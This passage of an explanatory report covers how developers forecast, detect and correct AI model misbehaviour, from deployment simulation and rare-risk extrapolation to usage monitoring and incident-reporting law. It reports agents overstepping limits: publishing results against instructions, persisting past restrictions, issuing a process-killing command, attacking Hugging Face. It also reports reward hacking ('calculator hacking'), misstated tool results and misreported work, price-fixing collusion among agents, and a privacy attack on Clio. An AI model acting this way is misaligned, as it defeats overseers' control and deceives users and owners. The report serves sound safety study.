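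The mixed town also had an agent that voted for its own removal after the town's government and the agent's relationships broke down. Emergence called this the first recorded case of an agent choosing to end its own existence. The vote is in the log, but it is weak evidence about what an agent wants. Emergence had provided votes on removing agents, along with diaries and records of alliances and conflicts, so a tragic ending was one of the stories the agents could easily act out.

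Emergence AI says it ran each town several times and saw the same broad patterns, but its published figures come from one representative run. It does not present the results as causal claims about the models. The company also has a commercial interest in the results. According to Verdict, it builds agent systems for businesses, and its chief executive used the study to argue for a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system obeys certain rules.

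### What field studies can and cannot establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can behave in a certain way. Ash wiped its email setup for a stranger, and others can check this in the published logs. But we also need to know that an agent acted, and we don't know this for many Moltbook posts because a person may have written them.

A single successful attack is very weak evidence of how often that attack works. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. If an attack works 2 per cent of the time, 100 independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If it works half the time, a handful of attempts will probably be enough. A report of one success is consistent with both rates, but an owner would respond very differently to them. Estimating the rate requires a count of all the attempts, including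 unreported ones.

Brach and colleagues trained an open-weight model on agents' posts from Moltbook, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6 to 18.7 per cent. When they trained the same model on an equal amount of material from Reddit, a site for humans, its score fell to 21.4 per cent. The drop with Reddit was about 85 per cent as large as the drop with Moltbook, so the Moltbook result alone is not good evidence that agents' writing is especially bad for other models.

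The simulated towns come closer to an experiment, since only the models differed. But the ten agents in a town influence one another, so they are not ten independent observations. If one agent starts a fire and the others retaliate, the log may contain dozens of crimes that all stem from that fire. To estimate how often a mixed population turns violent, researchers would have to run many mixed towns and count how many do.

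## How far such behaviour can be predicted before release

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to predict how often it will misbehave in known ways and whether it will misbehave in new ones. The developer can check the first prediction later by counting. The second is harder to make and to check, because nobody can count a behaviour until someone has noticed and described it. Developers can now forecast the frequency of common misbehaviour fairly well and of rare misbehaviour less well. There is very little evidence about how well they can find new kinds.

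### Replaying past conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI described a method called deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises it, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the details. There are five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the old reply and everything after it.
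2. The new model writes its own reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. For each kind on the list, a grader model with fixed instructions labels the replies. The share it labels is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

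Users have already chosen the subjects, so testers using this method do not have to imagine what people will ask. The replays are also hard to recognise as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of replays and 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of each group of conventional tests. But OpenAI left out business accounts, its coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of how people use its models.

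### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.4 with 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from hateful content to claims that unfinished work was complete. It registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The new forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

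OpenAI compared the simulation with hard prompts taken from past conversations that earlier models had handled badly. In 13 cases of prohibited content across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92 per cent), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent). Only four of the cases concern GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the hard prompts got two.

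Three of the hard prompts' six failures were for extremist content. Every model had scored zero on those prompts, so they could not indicate the direction of change. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the simulation also covers behaviour for which OpenAI had no hard prompts. Across all categories, it correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the large changes.

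Predicting the actual rate is more difficult. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Prohibited sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
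| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the releases studied, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were more than ten times that. The forecast for misstated tool results correctly predicted that the rate would triple, which would have been a valuable warning, whereas the forecast for fabricated facts would have been falsely reassuring.

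It takes much less work to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better overall on OpenAI's main measure. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which OpenAI considers the most important. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change will always be inaccurate in categories selected because their rates changed.

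OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in rates beyond chance had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main cause of the simulation errors was software that differed from the version serving real users, and says it has since fixed this. It also found that rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than they did between one model and the next, so using only the latest conversations might help.

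### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 showed a new misbehaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

After releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI ran the automated audit on a simulated release and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the real one. The audit examined new replies that GPT-5.1 wrote to messages from older conversations, so those conversations did not need to contain any calculator hacking. Replaying old conversations can therefore reveal a new behaviour if the old messages are enough to prompt it.

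This single success involved a fairly common behaviour and came after the fact. GPT-5.4 could not provide a second test because OpenAI found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with it. OpenAI had calculated how common a new kind would have to be for the audit to find it reliably, assuming that the audit never misses a kind that occurs at least ten times. At a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, about 20 cases would be expected in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5 per cent chance of fewer than ten. The calculation is sound, but there is little evidence for the assumption.

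The audit also looked only for misalignment. OpenAI's study lists calculator hacking as the only significant new case of the period, although the goblins appeared with GPT-5.1 too. A simple comparison of word frequencies in the old and new replies might have caught them.

### What outsiders can predict

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so outside researchers need a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations, recorded from April 2023 to May 2024, from volunteers who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to the release of their chats. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which five of the company's newer models rewrote the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. The researchers then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the rewritten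 replies with the rates in real use.

The WildChat forecasts were rough but useful. About 95 per cent were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, for behaviours whose frequencies differed by up to 10,000 times. In OpenAI's main study, which covered fewer models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the WildChat tests at a rate similar to the real one.

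Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing them in the chain of thought.

The forecasts were much less accurate for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, such as misreporting completed work, promising to work in the background and misstating tool results. Their errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, because the average error for all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. Part of the reason for the larger errors must be that WildChat contains little agentic work.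 About 67 per cent of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. But calculator hacking was also the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 with recent conversations, so imperfect simulation of tools may also contribute.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies. Each answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether anything in the replies was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit built around invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. Behaviour in ordinary conversations may therefore help predict behaviour in extreme situations. But Sheahan and Carroll say that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as following instructions badly. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge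 may favour OpenAI models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur 12,500 times a day. Researchers have to extrapolate to estimate the risk from rarer failures.

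In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. A model's replies to the same query vary, so a single reply shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. A query with a p of 1 in 10,000 and one with a p of 1 in a billion will both almost always pass a single test, but the first is more worrying.

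Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. (The logarithms are natural.) Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the heights of rare floods, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share often falls roughly along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

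They find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one query in n will exceed, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ:

ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the answer back into a probability.

In an invented example, testers measure 1,000 queries and fit a line on which one query in 100 has a p of at least 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−4. This gives a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. If the testers had sampled only one reply to each query, they would almost certainly have seen no failure. For 100,000 queries, log n is about 11.5, so ψ = −(11.5 − 19.5)/(−5.68), or about −1.41, and p is about 1.7 per cent. The worst query in a deployment of that size would produce the behaviour about once in every 60 attempts. The same result can be reached by multiplying the exponent of p by two-thirds for each tenfold increase in the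 number of queries, which takes it from −6 at 100 queries to −4 at 1,000, −2.67 at 10,000 and −1.78 at 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes they tried, the smallest of which was 100 requests, the share was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a normal distribution, produced forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

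A second experiment is closer to the problem of new applications. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about, for example, whether to accept changes that would temporarily shut it down. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.14 for the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

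In both experiments, the test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same generated collection. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen for its large error.

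They attribute such errors partly to rare kinds of input. In one of their constructed experiments, 0.32 per cent of prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts had an 87 per cent chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 almost always contained at least one. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and no method of fitting it can show what effect the missing ones would have. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models so that their worst failures became easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments, but by a factor of only about 3 on the toxic prompts. Their language models had at most 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model trained to lower its risk score may learn to misbehave in ways the score does not measure.

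When p is small, measuring it takes many replies, because most are harmless. For most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues therefore used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but ignores every other wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to count all harmful replies with fewer samples. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful replies, sample from the copy and correct for the steering. If a harmful reply is 100 times as likely from the copy as from the original, it counts as one hundredth of a case. This let them estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

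Their results also show that a single reply can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of them when asked each one 10,000 times. The worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings of one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

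Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30 per cent of the reworded requests to forecast accurately the worst cases in the other 70 per cent. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group closely resembled others in the first. The result therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests, but not about new kinds of request. Their method also requires access to the model's parameters. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that does not need this access, but its users still have to specify which prompts they expect and how often they expect each one.

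### Uses that do not exist yet

All these methods estimate what a model will do with a particular collection of prompts. Past conversations cannot contain uses that people have not yet invented. Replaying the requests Grok received in autumn 2025 would probably have shown that it undressed people in images, but not how many more users would ask for this once the feature had a public button.

Changes in what users wrote caused only modest prediction errors across the GPT-5 releases, but these were similar models in the same product over about seven months. OpenAI warns against treating them as evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do. Products can also change faster than models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix to the safety report about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Conversations with a chatbot are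 a poor guide to how people will use such agents.

A replay also leaves everything before the new reply unchanged, including the older model's side of the conversation. If a new model would gradually lead people towards harm, a single reply may not show it. This limitation may matter little for common misbehaviour, since OpenAI's preliminary experiments with several simulated turns did not produce noticeably better forecasts. However, those experiments were not designed to detect such gradual changes.

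### Simulating tools

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second language model simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, this model writes what the tool would probably have returned.

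OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. At first, when GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

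GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so a different judge might notice flaws that it missed. Simulated tools are also likely to be least accurate when a new model behaves in a new way, because the original session helps most when the new agent does roughly what the old one did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that kept trying for an hour to get past a restriction where earlier models had given up. The earlier models' records contain no tool results for the later attempts, so the simulator would have to invent them.

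### Tests with other agents

Other agents pose a similar problem, but they also react to the model. Suppose a new model is one of several sellers in a market. A replay can show whether it would propose a fixed price to its rivals, but not whether they would accept, because their recorded messages are replies to the old model. Testers have to run the whole group to find out.

Developers' safety reports contain few such tests so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business described earlier. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude,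 a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it interacted much more with the other agents overall.

The agent safety sections of more recent cards concentrate on other dangers. Anthropic's summaries for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both list malicious use of coding and computer agents, influence campaigns run by an agent, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an agent reads). The tests for these dangers check whether a single agent resists a bad instruction or a hostile text. Agents will meet both, so the tests are necessary, but a model could pass them all and still fix prices with its competitors. Anderson's survey also found some basic multi-agent tests in the card for Opus 5.

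A market simulation can reveal a tendency that single-agent tests would miss. Repeating it shows how often the behaviour occurs in that market but not in real use, because nobody yet has a representative record of which agents interact, how often and for what purpose. WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, approximates how people talk to a chatbot, but no public equivalent exists for groups of agents.

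### Release in stages

Developers can also give a model to a few people before releasing it and watch what it does. In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The company saw several kinds of misbehaviour that its tests had missed. In one case the model published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only in the company's internal chat.

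OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement may be generous, since one of the missed actions was a command that, had it not timed out, would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

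OpenAI has since made such stages routine. GPT-6 Astra had a period of restricted internal use before more employees could use it as a coding agent. The company also planned to offer its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers before other users.

Releasing a model to a small group first can reveal uses and reactions that nobody predicted, because real people are using it with real tools, and it limits the damage from any failure. But a small group, like a small test, will miss rare failures because it runs too few tasks. If a failure occurs once in 50,000 tasks and 200 employees run 50 tasks each, the chance that any of them sees it is 18 per cent. Employees of an AI company also use a model differently from the public. For example, few of them are likely to ask it for advice about a divorce.

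Even a large trial is useful only if the developer measures the right things and reads the complaints. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in its trial of the GPT-4o update, and Microsoft missed complaints from its trial in India.

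## How such behaviour is found and corrected after release

When a fault gets past both the tests and the small trial groups, the public is the first to see it. What happens next depends largely on whether the person who sees it can tell that something is wrong and has a reason to complain.

Users are good at noticing odd or unpleasant behaviour in a single conversation. They reported Bing's insults, and their complaints about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar tone led OpenAI to discover the model's habit of mentioning goblins. They are worse at noticing faults they enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, or faults they cannot see, such as sentences that Whisper added to a medical transcript.

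Some harm falls on people who never used the product, such as the women whose photographs Grok altered. Journalists and research groups could count the altered pictures because Grok posted them publicly. Most chatbot conversations are private, so only the developer can study them in large numbers.

### From a complaint to a repair

A complaint usually arrives as a screenshot or pasted text, which anyone can edit. The developer can look for the original in its logs, but a journalist usually can't. The developer's staff then try to reproduce the behaviour. If they can't, that is weak evidence that the complaint was wrong, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. If a prompt triggers the fault on average once in 200 attempts, a tester who tries it 100 times has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it.

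Once staff have confirmed the fault, they need to find out how common it is and when it occurs. OpenAI did this for the goblins, which it traced first to one personality and then to a reward.

A developer can often act before it knows the cause. Changing the system prompt takes hours, and OpenAI did this first when GPT-4o became sycophantic. But the underlying tendency remains, so anyone who runs the model under a different system prompt may still encounter it. Adding limits to the product is nearly as quick. Microsoft capped the length of Bing conversations, and X restricted who could make images.

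Filters, separate programs that check requests or answers, can block a known kind of output but also make mistakes. Developers can also return users to an earlier version, which took about a day for GPT-4o. This works only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and it undoes the update's improvements. Retraining can change the behaviour itself, but it is the slowest method, and the fix may come too late for a model already in training, as happened with the goblins in GPT-5.5.

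### Why open weights cannot be recalled

All these repairs depend on the model running on the developer's computers. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model's parameters can run the model, copy the files and pass them on without contacting the developer. The developer can publish a corrected version and take down the old one, but can't delete existing copies or make anyone switch.

Filters, monitoring and the developer's system prompt are not part of the parameters, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. That person can also train the model further and remove its refusals. The developer sees none of the resulting conversations and may never learn of a fault unless somebody reports it.

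Since August 2026, European regulators have had the power to order recalls of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Such an order could stop the developer of an open model from distributing it, but existing copies would still work.

Open release helps with repair because outsiders can look inside the model and try remedies themselves, as researchers did when they limited drift from the assistant's character. A downloaded copy also stays the same until its owner changes it, so earlier test results still apply to it.

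### Studying use without reading the conversations

Developers that host their own models have the opposite problem, because they have millions of conversations that are too numerous and too private for staff to read. In December 2024 Anthropic described an early solution. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how a language model can do the reading and pass only general descriptions to people:

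1. A model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. A second model gives each cluster a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. The system drops clusters that come from too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any whose description still contains private information.
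5. The system arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts can explore on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they knew. It assigned 94 per cent to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. It did not think it could foresee every risk, so it ran Clio after the release. It also used Clio before the American elections that year. For this safety work, Anthropic turned off two privacy protections that it uses in ordinary studies, the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff could trace results to individual accounts.

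Clio found a spam network that nobody would have seen in one conversation. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and each request looked harmless on its own. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's filters. They had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful, but had flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in a cluster of role-play without limits on sensitive themes.

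The abuses Tamkin and colleagues describe were all things people did with Claude. Clio is less suited to finding odd behaviour by the model itself, because it usually groups conversations by subject. Mentions of goblins, for example, would be scattered across clusters about cooking, code and homework. Analysts could ask the first model to note unusual metaphors in each answer, but they would only think to do this if they already suspected a problem with the metaphors.

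Clio also misses rare behaviour. With a minimum cluster size of 50, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would need a sample of about 5 million to form a cluster. That would cost only about $2,400, but the software would still have to group the 50 cases together. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio cannot prove a behaviour absent, will miss a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot show what people did after the conversation.

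Later studies have often been narrower. In its 2026 study of personal guidance, for example, Anthropic graded conversations for sycophancy. Grading measures how often a fault occurs, which a map of subjects does not, but it only covers faults that someone has thought to look for.

In August 2026 Anthropic also let some external researchers study usage with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published descriptions of clusters. Auditors hired to attack the system could not identify any user. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, had more success attacking a local copy of Clio filled partly with invented medical chats. They planted conversations designed to make the summaries reveal what one target had written. Knowing only the target's age, sex and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases, and were almost never wrong when they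 claimed success.

The attacker must know something about the target and be able to insert conversations, and the attack succeeded less often when the system analysed more chats. But the attack shows that several imperfect layers of protection can fail together. Annamalai and colleagues favour systems with a mathematical guarantee of privacy, such as Urania. Tamkin and colleagues had thought such guarantees would be hard to apply to Clio because it produces detailed written descriptions.

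### Turning failures into new tests

Developers can turn a failure seen in use into a test for the next model. OpenAI did this in 2026 with the incidents from its internal trial of a model built to work alone for long periods. The new tests covered long tasks, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to a result that no one would have approved. A new monitor could pause a session and ask the user whether to continue.

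OpenAI found that improving the model on tests built from these incidents led to safer behaviour in use. By contrast, Anthropic's training on imitation blackmail scenarios had improved the test score without improving behaviour in separate audits. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's tests came from the kind of work its employees went on to give the model, while Anthropic's audits covered situations far from the training material. Tests built from incidents should therefore be most useful for preventing similar incidents.

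OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, and it changed the training, the monitoring and the controls available to users in the same period. It also notes that a model may not repeat its misbehaviour when someone replays the situation, so a single replay without misbehaviour proves little.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the company for pausing and for publishing the details. He objects that developers now expect their models to be misaligned and respond only as far as the next deployment requires. A model that remembers its instructions better may still be willing to get around them when they obstruct its task. OpenAI's results do not rule this out, because the safeguards can make incidents rarer without changing that willingness.

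A better test also cannot undo an incident. When the model published its results on a public site against instructions, OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries to the same contest. This did little harm, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

### What incident databases count

Public records of AI failures let developers learn from one another's mistakes. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly news articles, and its editors group those about the same event into one numbered incident. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and group news stories. The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have.

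Neither record measures how often AI systems fail. An event enters only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and persuades a journalist or contributor to write about it. If AI systems caused 1,000 harmful events in one year and the press covered 2 per cent of them, the database would grow by 20 incidents. If there were only 500 the next year, but after a scandal the press covered 8 per cent, it would grow by 40, even though the number of harmful events had halved.

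The number of entries in incident databases also doesn't reflect the size of each incident. Grok's millions of sexualised pictures might fill one entry or a handful, while a single wrongful arrest also fills one. Nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate without knowing how many times people used the system. The databases are much more useful as collections of examples, from which testers can learn what has gone wrong elsewhere.

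### What companies must report

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, since the developer has the logs. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission. The duty covers the most advanced models, and the chairs who led the drafting of the accompanying code of practice expected it to affect only about 5 to 15 companies.

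The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code sets a deadline for each type of incident, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or to a suitable authority such as the police if lives are in imminent danger.

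| Event | Rule | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU code | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | EU code | 5 days |
| Death | EU code | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | EU code | 15 days |
| Critical safety incident | SB 53 | 15 days |
| Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | SB 53 | 24 hours |

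Under the EU code, companies update the AI Office on an incident at least every four weeks until they have resolved it. Within 60 days of resolving it, they submit a final report that includes an analysis of the cause. They also agree to look for incidents in press reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, so a company that follows the code should not miss complaints as Microsoft did.

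SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody is killed or injured.
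- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

None of the main cases of unanticipated behaviour in public products appears to meet this definition, including Sydney's insults, the goblins, GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's undressing of women. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet it either. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

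More of these cases could be reportable under the EU code. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and Grok's pictures may have breached laws that protect fundamental rights. GPT-4o's flattery would qualify only if it led to serious harm, for instance to somebody's mental health, and the goblins would never qualify. Reporting depends on the damage done, so a company may find a completely new and worrying behaviour and not have to report it because nobody was hurt.

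*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation authorities collect reports of such near misses because they reveal a danger before anyone dies. The EU code calls for data on near misses only when they seem connected with a serious incident that did happen.

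Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a separate EU rule, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the most serious disruptions. The EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The reporting duty will therefore apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

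The public will learn little from the Californian reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting laws for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Whether users are test subjects

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers have to release models gradually, watch them closely and be ready to withdraw them. Two facts support this view: failures too rare to appear in testing can still occur once a model is widely used, and users have found uses that developers did not expect.

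Critics who accept all of that can still object to how companies do it. Volunteers in a drug trial learn the risks and agree to them, an independent committee reviews the plan, and the trial stops if too many people are harmed. ChatGPT's users accepted terms of service, while the women in Grok's pictures had not agreed to anything. OpenAI alone decided whether the trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had gone well.

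The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because most chatbot conversations carry little risk and a full clinical trial for each update would be absurd. But it is a fair challenge to the claim that developers cannot avoid learning from public use. Tests before release could have revealed some faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's willingness to undress people, with less harm.

OpenAI's best example of learning from use came from a limited trial among employees, which the company could pause. This supports staged release much more than finding faults after a model has reached hundreds of millions of people. The trial still affected outsiders, which is a reason to restrict what a model can do during a trial as well as who can use it.

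Developers also have to act on what they notice after release. OpenAI noticed the goblin behaviour in November 2025 but did not pursue it for months, a delay that was reasonable only because the behaviour was not dangerous. When companies publish their failures, as OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes done, other developers can test for the same faults before their users find them. Confidential reports to a regulator help other developers in this way only if the regulator passes on what it learns.
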